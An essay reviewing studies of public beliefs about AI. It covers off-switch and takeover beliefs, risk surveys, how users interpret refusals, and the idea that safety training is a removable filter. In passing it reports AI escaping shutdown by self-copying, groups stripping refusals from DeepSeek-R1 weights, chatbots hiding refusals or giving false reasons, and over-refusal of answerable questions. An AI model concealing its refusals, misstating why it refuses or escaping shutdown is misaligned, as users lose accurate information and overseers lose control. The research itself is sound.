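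Lai suggests that companies offer archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Carrying over notes would help users who think their companion consists of a shared history, but not the user who thinks that Rui is GPT-4o. Continued access would help that user, but it would also preserve any behaviour that the company had judged unsafe. These studies do not show that a belief in persistence causes people to reject safety changes. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that a change updates their assistant and the other half that the same change replaces it, then asking both groups whether they accept it.

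### "We can always turn it off"

The opposite belief is that a dangerous AI would last only as long as people let it. This is partly true. Most people use chatbots that run on a company's computers, so the company can withdraw them, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on two occasions. The European Union's AI Act also requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, and the OECD's AI principles call for ways to override or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm.

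Other arguments suggest that an off switch may not be enough. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a superintelligent AI could in theory copy itself across the internet, leaving no central switch, and that people might notice the danger too late. Even without such an AI, a company can't recall a model once others have downloaded its published weights. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that a catastrophe could unfold very quickly, that people with bad intentions could control the system, and that economies could come to depend on AI so heavily that shutting it down would be unthinkable. It also predicts that AI systems might attract devoted users who would resist a shutdown.

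The first removal of GPT-4o is a mild example of that prediction. OpenAI removed the model without technical difficulty but restored it within days because users objected. Nobody had shown that GPT-4o was about to cause a catastrophe, and users might react differently if someone had. Still, the episode shows that an owner who can switch a system off won't necessarily keep it off.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about safety research may have made experts less confident that AI systems can always be turned off, or experts who already doubted this may have been more likely to read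 that research.

No study of the general public appears to measure how common this belief is or whether it makes people less concerned about AI. The nearest question is in Bryson Gillette's poll, which asked whether AI can already act to avoid being shut down. Someone could answer yes and still expect people to succeed in shutting it down. The belief's effect on policy views is equally uncertain, since a person who trusts the off switch might see no need for new rules, or might want a law requiring every system to have one.

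## Which dangers people see and which they miss

Someone who trusts the off switch has a theory of how people would stop a disaster. People can also use their theory of how something works to judge what might go wrong, how likely that is and who would have caused it. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for a nut-free recipe because a dinner guest has an allergy. One thinks the chatbot copies recipes from cooking websites. This cook sees little danger, because somebody has presumably tested the recipe, and would blame the website for a mistake. The other thinks the chatbot composes each recipe word by word and could include a breakfast cereal that contains nuts, so this cook reads every label. Both know that an allergy can kill, but they take different precautions because they have different theories of how the chatbot works.

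### Radon in the basement

In the early 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models method for studying such theories. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain that people who write about risks usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, then blame the public when the message fails. The mental-models method starts by finding out what people already believe and what decision they face.

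*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2023), describes five steps for communicating about a hazard. Researchers ask people about their goals and options, and scientists about the relevant facts. They then draw an expert map of the causes, with an arrow wherever knowing one factor helps to predict another. Next they ask people in open-ended interviews how they explain the hazard, and compare the answers with the map. Finally they write a message and test it by having readers think aloud. The comparison can also reveal experts' mistakes. In Kenya, food-safety experts learned from interviews that shoppers feared the disinfectant used on chicken and so didn't want disinfected chicken.

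The best-known example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses and can cause lung cancer. Ann Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that in 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon near the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, while the public ranked it much lower. Half of any quantity of radon decays in about four days, so once a fan or a sealed floor keeps new gas out, less than 1% of the old gas is left after a month. But people in the interviews assumed that radon would contaminate a house for a very long time, as toxic waste contaminates a dump.

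Someone who thinks the contamination is permanent has little reason to test for it. A simple model shows why. Let p be the probability that a house has a high level of radon, H the harm of living with it, e the fraction of that harm that repairs would prevent, R the cost of repairs and T the cost of a test. The test is worth its cost if

p × (eH − R) > T

If e is zero, the left side can't be positive, however likely or deadly the person thinks radon is. A leaflet that only describes the cancer risk raises H but doesn't change e. Bostrom warns that such incomplete information may cause needless worry. The model leaves out some options, such as moving house. We also can't tell from the interviews how many people skipped a test for this reason. Many had never heard of radon, including 39% of people surveyed in Georgia in the early 1990s.

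A mistaken theory can also lead people to support measures that don't work. Bostrom's example is the belief that getting rid of spray cans would do a lot to limit global warming. She also points out that people can correctly understand what causes a risk without knowing how serious it is compared with others. A user may understand how a chatbot could invent a law and how it could reveal a stranger's address, and still not know which is the bigger problem.

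The method is harder to apply to AI than to radon because it needs an expert map of the risk. Experts can draw one for AI inventing references, but they disagree about which causal links belong on a map for humans losing control over AI. A lay belief that is missing from one expert's map may therefore be on another's.

### Fear without a mechanism

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues explained many judgments of risk without asking how people think a hazard works. They had people rate hazards on many characteristics and used statistics to find which ratings went together. According to Bostrom's review, the two groups of characteristics that matter most are dread (whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations) and familiarity (how well known, voluntary and controllable it is). People can rank hazards fairly well by annual deaths, but their ratings of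 risk also depend on these characteristics.

By this account, people neglect radon because they feel little dread of a natural gas in their own basement. In polls from the late 1980s, the public ranked chemical waste among the worst environmental risks. People would presumably rate a superintelligent AI high on dread and low on familiarity, whatever they believe about how it works.

The two accounts, both of which Baruch Fischhoff helped develop, overlap because whether a hazard seems controllable depends partly on what people think causes it. But the accounts can make different predictions. Suppose a leaflet explains how easily a fan removes radon. The mental-models account predicts more testing, because people now know they can fix the problem if a test finds it. If instead dread and unfamiliarity move people to act, the leaflet could reduce testing by making radon seem less frightening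 and more familiar.

### What people noticed about a chatbot called Waso

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) also compared lay accounts with an expert list of causes. The list had 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways in which generative AI goes wrong, from inventing facts to collecting data improperly. The researchers wrote two scenarios for each, many of them based on reported incidents, and four specialists checked each scenario. For three of the 24 scenarios, at least two specialists disagreed with the researchers about what had gone wrong, so the expert classification was itself uncertain in places.

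In August and September 2025, 960 US adults each read one scenario about a fictional chatbot, Waso. Half read only about the task, such as finding a nut-free recipe, and described something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (in the recipe example, the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and judged how likely something similar was to happen in the real world. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

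Of the people who had to think of a failure themselves, 27% mentioned made-up or false information and 28% mentioned poor answers, such as wordy or robotic ones. Few mentioned malicious use, improper data collection or companies' failure to explain what a product can't do. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures that appear in a chatbot's replies but often don't know about those that start earlier, when a company designs or releases the product.

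The sample contained about 60 people who used no generative AI, 380 who used it casually and 515 who called themselves proficient. Most non-users had a low opinion of its abilities and its effects on the world, while most casual and proficient users had a high opinion of both. Non-users were more likely to mention improper data collection, and one said that generative AI "is built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". A proficient user can therefore be good at spotting false answers but think little about where the training data came from. The comparison with non-users is uncertain because there were so few of them.

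People may also be aware of dangers they didn't mention. The survey asked for one thing that could go wrong with a particular task, and someone looking for fun places to visit would naturally think of a wrong address before the copyright of the training data. When the researchers described a failure, people overwhelmingly thought it was likely to happen, which suggests they can recognise many dangers they don't think of by themselves. Most scenarios also put the reader in the role of the user, who may not readily imagine using the AI to commit a crime.

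People's predictions of harm depended more on the task than on the type of failure. When Waso wrongly said that no African country begins with K, people worried about spreading false beliefs. The researchers classed this as the same failure of common sense as the cereal in the nut-free recipe, but people worried that the recipe would cause injury. People tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read what went wrong. This is evidence against giving folk theories too large a role, because anyone can see that a bad recipe might hurt an allergic guest without having a theory of chatbots. A theory matters more for judging how likely a chatbot is to give a bad recipe.

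Those likelihoods varied widely. Everyone who read about students having Waso write their essays thought it very likely, while only one person thought so about a summary that turned into gibberish. Only about 20 people read each version. People tended to rate physical harm as less likely than other harms. Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, in which people thought most risks on a general list were unlikely. How much danger people see therefore depends partly on whether researchers ask about a general category of risk or describe it in a story.

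### Who should deal with the harm

When Li and colleagues asked who should address the potential harms, 49% named governments or regulators, 47% named AI companies, 12% named users and 7% named the general public. These figures overlap because many people named more than one group, and 30% thought the work should not fall to a single group.

People generally assigned responsibility for each problem to whoever could act on its cause. They wanted governments and companies to deal with data collection, energy and water use, and weak guardrails, and they wanted users to check answers and avoid relying on them too much. But people didn't need a detailed theory to hold companies responsible, and one participant gave "They built it" as the reason.

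The question was about who should act, not who is to blame. A person may blame a careless lawyer for filing invented court cases and still want the company to make such inventions rarer. This may be why users are mentioned less often here than in the interviews by Volpato and colleagues, where many people who used AI for emotional support held the user mainly responsible for a bad outcome.

### Seventy-one predictions

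A much broader survey comes from Germany. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. The sample resembled the German population in age, gender and education, and each person rated 15 statements chosen at random. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100, on which zero is neutral. These are some of the averages:

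| Prediction | Likelihood | Personal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 |
| AI administers justice | −29 | 65 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | 57 |
| AI has its own consciousness | −11 | 51 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 |
| AI is humorous | −18 | −23 |

Across all 71 statements, the average risk rating was 35 and the average benefit rating was −5. The averages partly reflect the choice of statements, many of which describe something bad.

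The ratings are hard to interpret as estimates of danger, whether "risk" meant severity alone or severity combined with likelihood. People rated AI judges as riskier than the destruction of humanity, even though they thought AI judges were less likely and less deadly. About 230 people rated each statement, so chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap. Perhaps people found it easier to imagine themselves in front of an AI judge. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings capture quick impressions rather than careful assessments.

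### How experts compare

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner and colleagues compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Petrova reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026) that most of the data came from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT set off a surge of news about AI. A journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026.

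On average, the experts saw less risk (19 versus 35) and more benefit (15 versus −5). They thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely, and more likely to improve health or favour certain groups of people. The two groups mostly agreed about which developments would be good or bad (their ratings correlated at .86).

Brauner and colleagues also calculated how much each group's overall opinion of AI, which they call its value, depends on perceived risk and benefit. On the scale from −100 to 100, their results are

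Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Perceived benefit affects experts' opinions of AI about three times as much as perceived risk does, and the public's about twice as much. If perceived risk rose by 50 points, the public's opinion would fall by 18 points and the experts' by 10.

The public likes AI less than experts do mostly because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit. The public also gives more weight to risk, but this explains little of the gap. The average value was −4 for experts and −20 for the public. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit into the public's equation gives about 0, and putting the public's averages into the experts' equation gives about −20, so the gap remains when the weights are swapped.

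The experts' ratings also varied more from one statement to the next, which Brauner and colleagues interpret as a more nuanced view. Some of that variation is probably noise, because only about 25 experts rated each statement and small samples produce more extreme averages.

These experts are a comparison group, so a public answer that differs from theirs is not necessarily wrong. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and public email addresses, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Older members of the public saw more risk than younger ones, so age may account for part of the gap between the public and the experts.

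The gap also appears in the US. In surveys from 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at Pew Research Center found that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. But neither comparison shows that different theories of AI cause the gap. The German survey, for instance, asked how likely it was that humans would lose control of AI, but not how people thought that would happen.

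### Does the theory or the feeling come first?

People may like or dislike AI first and then choose a theory that fits. Someone who dislikes AI has a motive to believe that it steals and schemes, as someone who enjoys using it does to believe that it's only a tool. They can do this without being dishonest, because many theories are in circulation, few people can check them, and the one that fits a person's feelings is likely to sound right. The non-user who called generative AI theft may have avoided it because of that belief, as Li and colleagues suggest, or may have adopted the belief after deciding to avoid it.

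The German data partly support this objection. People who saw more benefit in AI generally saw less risk. The correlation was −.64, which means that perceived benefit accounts for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk. Age and gender account for only 4%, or 6% when combined with people's ratings of their own readiness for technology in general and for AI in particular. Many useful things are also dangerous, so risk and benefit need not be opposites. Psychologists explain the pattern by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which a general good or bad feeling influences both judgments. Part of the correlation may also arise because the same people answered both questions on similar scales within a few minutes.

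Knowledge of AI doesn't have a consistent effect either. Germans who felt more prepared for AI saw slightly less risk in it. But Lee and colleagues, in a study cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk. Johnson (1993) had already questioned treating knowledge and ignorance as two ends of one scale.

None of these surveys measured people's theories together with their general attitude, trust and experience, so they can't show how much a theory explains beyond those factors. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected helped predict trust, but partly because of how warm they made AI sound, which is close to a general attitude. A folk theory probably explains little of how worried someone is about AI overall, but it may explain more about which precaution they take, as it did for the two cooks.

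In experiments with the fictional assistant Corion, reading that it acted autonomously slightly raised perceived harm from AI. This is some evidence that beliefs about how AI works can shape feelings about it, but feelings may also shape beliefs. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read a cheerful or an upsetting story about AI that says nothing about how it works, then ask which theories they find convincing. If the upsetting story made people more likely to believe that chatbots have aims of their own, that would show that feelings can influence folk theories.

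Experiments that change people's folk theories of AI should also measure which fears change. Suppose researchers tell half the participants that a chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation. If the explanation reduces worry by changing their theory, they should worry less that the chatbot is learning their secrets as they type, but just as much about invented facts or lost jobs. If all three worries decrease, the explanation has probably just made them feel better about AI in general.

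Researchers could also survey the same people several times and estimate two equations:

risk₂ = a + b × risk₁ + c × theory₁

theory₂ = d + f × theory₁ + g × feeling₁

The numbers 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later surveys, and "theory" measures how strongly a person holds a particular belief. If c is clearly above zero, people who held the theory more strongly in the first survey came to see more risk than others who started with the same level of concern. If g differs from zero, earlier feelings predict later theories. Both could be true. The first equation would also need to include earlier feelings, since these could cause both the theory and the later rise in concern. Even then, a frightening news story between the surveys could make the theory appear to raise concern if the people who already held it were also the most likely to read the story.

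## How users interpret refusals and other safeguards

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user sees the refusal but not its cause. A man chatting with an AI about getting older mentioned that one drink now made him tired. The AI answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. Perhaps a filter reacted to the mention of alcohol, the company wanted to avoid lawsuits, or the model had been trained to avoid health topics. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), who interviewed him for *Beyond the Single Turn*, report that he no longer felt the chatbot was on his side and wasn't sure how it would use what he had told it.

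How users explain a refusal affects whether they see it as legitimate. The table lists the main explanations. Most of the evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' interviews with six people who used chatbots for mental health support. The evidence on inability comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals worded as a lack of ability.

| What the user thinks happened | What that implies about the refusal | Evidence that users think so |
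| --- | --- | --- |
| A filter or safety system reacted to certain words | A mistake if the request was harmless, but nothing personal | Documented: one user spoke of "tripping the system" |
| The company is protecting itself | It serves the company, even if the request was risky | Partly documented: one user called refusals "corporate", but fear of liability is an inference |
| Someone is censoring a political or cultural view | Illegitimate, unless the user accepts the censor's authority | Partly documented: one user blamed Western norms, but political censorship is an inference |
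| The chatbot disapproves of the user | Legitimate only if the user did ask for something wrong | Documented: users described shame and blame |
| The chatbot lacks the ability | Legitimate, if disappointing | Partly documented: people thought the AI was less confident when it refused |

"Documented" means only that someone in a study described a refusal this way. It is not an estimate of how many people would. The middle column is also an inference, because neither study asked people whether they considered a refusal legitimate.

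### Moral reasons and missing apologies

The wording of a refusal gives users some clues about why the model refused, but they aren't always reliable. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. Companies decide what to train their models to refuse, but a user who suspects that company policy is behind a refusal will rarely see it mentioned.

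OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Fifty-five percent of refusals included an offer to help with something else, and 39% included some safer information.

Requests about suicide and self-harm got the most sympathetic refusals, but about 40% of these refusals still described what the user wanted as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude, and that people in this situation may already feel ashamed. Some attempts at sympathy could also offend. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, one model suggested that the user see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others.

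The 70% figure overstates how often models criticise the user, because the category includes any refusal that cites harm or illegality. For example, "This could injure someone" gives an ethical reason but hardly criticises the user. Li and colleagues also analysed only the models' replies, so their study can't show whether a moral tone makes anyone feel judged.

### What people prefer when the answer is no

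Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how 480 US adults reacted to chatbot refusals. Each person asked each of four chatbots two questions, for a total of 3,840 questions and replies. The researchers gave the person an innocent motive for one of the two questions and a malicious motive for the other. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. Half the participants got full answers to their innocent questions and refusals to their malicious ones, and the other half got the reverse.

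The refusals came in four styles: a flat no, a no with a reason, a no with an offer of related information, and what the researchers call partial compliance, which was a vague, general answer with no mention that anything had been withheld. The table shows how much each style changed people's ratings compared with a full answer, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
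| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related information | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial answers cut the negative effects of a flat refusal by more than half on every measure. The loss of satisfaction, for example, was 59% smaller. But the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely gave partial answers, and the reward models that developers use to score replies during training often ranked partial answers last.

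People rated the partial answer as more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason, even though the partial answer concealed that it was a refusal. They could judge only how open a response seemed. A company that chose its refusal style by these ratings would hide its safeguards.

The motive had almost no effect on average. It explained 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the style of reply explained 22%. But this average conceals two opposite effects, which appear when the terms of the researchers' more detailed regression are added up. For someone with an innocent motive, a flat refusal changed the appropriateness rating, compared with a full answer, by

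−2.41 − 0.64 = −3.05

where −2.41 is the effect of the refusal and −0.64 the effect of a reply that doesn't suit the motive. For someone with a malicious motive, the refusal suits the motive and the full answer doesn't, so the change was

(−2.41 + 0.33 + 0.11) − (0.33 − 0.64) = −1.66

where 0.33 is the effect of the malicious motive and 0.11 the extra effect of combining it with a flat refusal. People therefore objected to the refusal only about half as much when they were supposed to be up to no good. Zheng and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that malicious users react worse to refusals. They base it on the interaction terms (such as the 0.11), which can't be interpreted alone because whether a reply suits the motive depends entirely on the other variables.

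Nobody in the study actually had a malicious motive, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously people played their roles. The questions were harmless on their face, including "How do vaccines work?" and one about the benefits of a balanced diet. Few people would expect a chatbot to refuse those, so the results may not apply to a request for instructions for making a bomb.

Users' satisfaction with a refusal doesn't show that it protects anyone. People were most satisfied with full answers even when they had been assigned a malicious motive. A partial answer protects people if it leaves out whatever would have enabled the harm. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to examine what people could do with the answer, not just how they rate the chatbot.

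### A wrong answer or none

Nahar and colleagues found the same problem with refusals meant to prevent errors. In February 2026, 599 US adults each read 18 questions with replies from an AI. Some replies were true, some were false, and none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. The refusals began with "I'm unable to answer that question" or very similar words. Half of the groups that saw refusals also got a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough information or that it had found conflicting information.

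People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but the increase was not statistically significant when there were four, perhaps because repeated reasons sound like excuses.

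In an experiment, people rated an AI's answers as equally accurate whether or not it sometimes declined to answer. They did not take refusals as a sign that the AI was more careful or its other answers more reliable. They were correct, because the researchers had made half of the answers false in every group. Researchers have not yet tested whether people would notice if a chatbot's refusals did make its other answers more reliable.

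Refusals didn't damage people's overall opinion of the AI, at least over 18 questions, except among people who strongly disliked uncertainty. They preferred the AI that never refused, and were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that dissatisfaction alone isn't enough reason to make a system refuse less.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

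Tang and colleagues studied people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had a relationship with a chatbot and something at stake. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the US, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

Several interviewees took refusals as personal rejection. One man said he became angry and sad when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him about a subject, as if he were losing a friend. Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help during an online quarrel, despite knowing that it was "just the machine with safety protocols". This user's theory of the refusal was reasonable but did not prevent the hurt, so explaining how safeguards work may do little to make refusals less painful.

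Others objected that the chatbot had misunderstood them. A woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance was considering how to use a prayer in a ritual when ChatGPT told her it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. She found such replies insulting and thought they applied Western norms to her religious practice. She also said "the safety model" had interrupted her, and described it as clearly different from the main system. She may have been right, since ChatGPT could switch models mid-chat.

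Users disagreed with the experimental results about gentle refusals. One woman who talked to her chatbot regularly said blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she still preferred them because she could tell what was happening. She called the softer kind "camouflage" and said it polluted the voice she relied on for support. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment saw each style once and had little chance to recognise it. Someone who meets the same evasive phrases every week may come to resent them, so the style people prefer in a short experiment could become the one they like less after months of use.

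This woman liked that the companion app Replika said it was still learning how to talk about a topic. That wording makes the refusal seem like the software's fault instead of the user's. But if the company has deliberately blocked the topic, the explanation is false, and a user who believes it may expect the chatbot to discuss the topic once it has learned more.

The professionals worried more about what would happen without refusals. They generally supported sending people in crisis to human help, because nobody could predict how a distressed person would take anything else the AI said. But one said that simply giving out a crisis number could feel as if the AI was hanging up, and another said that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. A therapist who has to break a client's trust in an emergency can try to repair it afterwards, but the professionals doubted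 that a chatbot could.

Users and professionals criticised how chatbots decide to refuse. In one scenario, a user asked where to find methamphetamine. A professional understood why the AI would disengage, but said a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. The person might, for instance, have a landlord who would accept it instead of rent. Users wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before refusing, and both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people came to depend on them.

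Whether a referral helps depends partly on what help the person can reach. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT was right to tell him to seek help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The woman who preferred blunt refusals feared that calling the 988 crisis line could bring the police to her door. Some of the standard wording that users dismiss as corporate may come from legal requirements. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

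When survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64. The sample was small, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so they probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. The study shows how refusals can hurt people, but it doesn't measure how often they do or how many people they protect.

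### When users are right to be suspicious

Users may have good reason to distrust a refusal or the explanation for it, since either can be wrong. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of made-up answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. O'Brien and colleagues found that the reasons chatbots gave programmers for refusing weren't always correct.

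Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political topics every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Chinese law requires AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so a user who suspects that one of these refusals is political censorship is probably right.

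The reasons models gave for refusing were often doubtful. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It gave this reason for refusing to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages on other subjects. Models sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

Refusals also changed without announcement. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated. The same week, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. Dai and colleagues say they can't tell whether the two events were connected. GPT-4.1 had also started refusing more pages on the subject. Because a model's responses vary between attempts, the researchers asked it 100 times to repeat the page "Abortion". It refused openly 88 times.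 The other 12 times, it failed to repeat the text but gave no indication of this.

People rarely ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, so these rates don't show how often it wrongly refuses ordinary questions. They do show that a suspicious user isn't necessarily misinformed. A mistaken refusal and a justified one can be worded identically, so a user who has met several mistaken ones may stop believing the justified ones.

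Other safeguards are hidden from users, who therefore can't interpret them. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it once produced a different text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". They call such hidden refusals deceptive. The same criticism would also apply to the partial answers that people liked in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), a separate small model rewrites harmful answers before anyone sees them. The 57 people who judged the rewrites valued keeping the original meaning and marked rewrites down for small grammatical errors. A user who saw only a good rewrite would have no reason to suspect that there had been another answer, and so couldn't object to the change.

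### The belief in a removable filter

One of the six misconceptions Lin lists, which applies to refusals in general, is that safety training is a removable filter. People who believe this imagine a neutral or "true" model underneath that would answer freely without the filter.

The belief that safeguards cover up a neutral model is partly right, because companies can sometimes add or remove separate filters without retraining the model. But safety training changes the model's weights, so it produces a different model instead of covering up the old one. The earlier model wasn't neutral either, because it had already absorbed the biases and omissions of its training texts.

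DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download, has both kinds of safeguard. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who runs the model on their own computer avoids those filters but still gets refusals or the Chinese government's position, because training built these responses into the weights. Independent groups have removed much of this censorship, some by training the model further on factual answers and others by editing the weights directly. The modified models reportedly kept most of their performance on standard tests.

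The belief that removing a model's safeguards would reveal a neutral model is more wrong about neutrality than about removal. Experts with access to the weights can remove much of a model's refusal behaviour, sometimes with little loss of ability. But the resulting model isn't neutral, because its answers reflect the choices of whoever retrained or edited it.

People who believe that a filter hides a chatbot's true model have a reason to see every refusal as censorship, since they think somebody is stopping the chatbot from giving its honest answer. To them, a refusal to explain how to make a poison is much like a refusal to discuss Tiananmen. The belief can also lead politicians to assume that a company can add any restriction without affecting the rest of the product, and users to assume that removing one would only get rid of the refusals. Lin warns against both assumptions, because safety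 training can also change a model's style and the range of subjects it handles well. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes stops reasoning step by step when part of a question is politically sensitive.

No study appears to have measured how common this belief is, or tested whether people who hold it are less willing to accept refusals. Lin calls it "a common view" but gives no figures. Lin illustrated the other five misconceptions with publishers' AI policies, but found no explicit example of this one there. A survey would need careful wording, because someone who says that a chatbot has a safety filter may be right. Asking what would be left if the company had never done any safety training would measure the belief more directly.

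## Why some users work around safeguards

Someone who believes a filter is hiding a chatbot's honest answer has a reason to try to get past it. Nobody appears to have tested whether people with this belief try more often than others. Researchers know more about older technologies, having studied why people ignore security advice and how they respond to social media moderation.

### Who would hack an ordinary computer?

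*Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identifies eight folk theories from interviews with home computer users, four about viruses and other malicious software and four about hackers. People used these theories to choose security software and decide which expert advice to follow, and each theory made some of the advice look pointless.

In one folk theory, hackers are criminals who go after "big fish", such as rich people and large companies. Someone with this theory and a modest bank balance doesn't expect to be a target. If the theory is right, it is sensible for them to skip security software and updates, which take time and sometimes money. But many attackers take over ordinary computers to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that they use to attack somebody else, and almost any computer is useful for this. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly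 because they exploit this kind of gap in people's theories. Telling this person that hackers are dangerous wouldn't change their behavior, since they already agree, but explaining that hackers want their computer rather than their money might.

In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users. Many had only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they took precautions. Firmer beliefs may lead people to protect themselves, or people who care about security may both form firmer beliefs and take more precautions. People also skip safeguards without deciding to. In *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, Wash and Rader point out that someone who clicks on a shady link often doesn't realise they are making a security decision.

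### Hidden limits on who sees a post

Social media users call it shadowbanning when a platform hides their posts, or shows them to fewer people, without telling them. Reddit hides some users' posts from everyone else. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) reports that YouTube and Facebook have openly acknowledged reducing the reach of what they call "borderline content". Yet platforms have also attributed reports of shadowbanning to technical glitches or users' failure to write engaging posts, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2022). *The shadow banning controversy* (Savolainen, 2022) describes users' beliefs about shadowbanning as "algorithmic folklore", which people pass on informally and which can conflict with the official account.

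In a survey of 1,006 social media users that Inforrm cites, 9.2% said a platform had shadowbanned them. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, 39% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned blamed their political views and 29% their positions on social issues (Thakur, *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*). *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that people in the Center's survey most often reached this conclusion after noticing a fall in engagement, such as likes and comments (44%), or checking from a second account whether their posts were visible (42%).

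Checking from a second account is a much better test of the strict form than a fall in engagement, because a post that is merely dull will still be visible. But it can't show whether the platform is recommending a post less often. A fall in engagement is a poor test of either form because it has many other possible causes. Suchow and colleagues asked Reddit users who had checked for a shadowban what had made them suspicious. Sixteen percent cited less engagement than they expected, 10.6% a removed post and 5.5% something controversial they had written. Some of the signs people mentioned were technical faults that a shadowban could not have caused, which helps explain why nearly all the suspicions on that forum were false.

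False suspicions still affect what people post. Suchow and colleagues point out that users who think a platform is biased against their group may avoid subjects that no rule forbids. Ibrahim and Girmay cite research on TikTok creators who changed what they posted to test for a suspected penalty or escape it.

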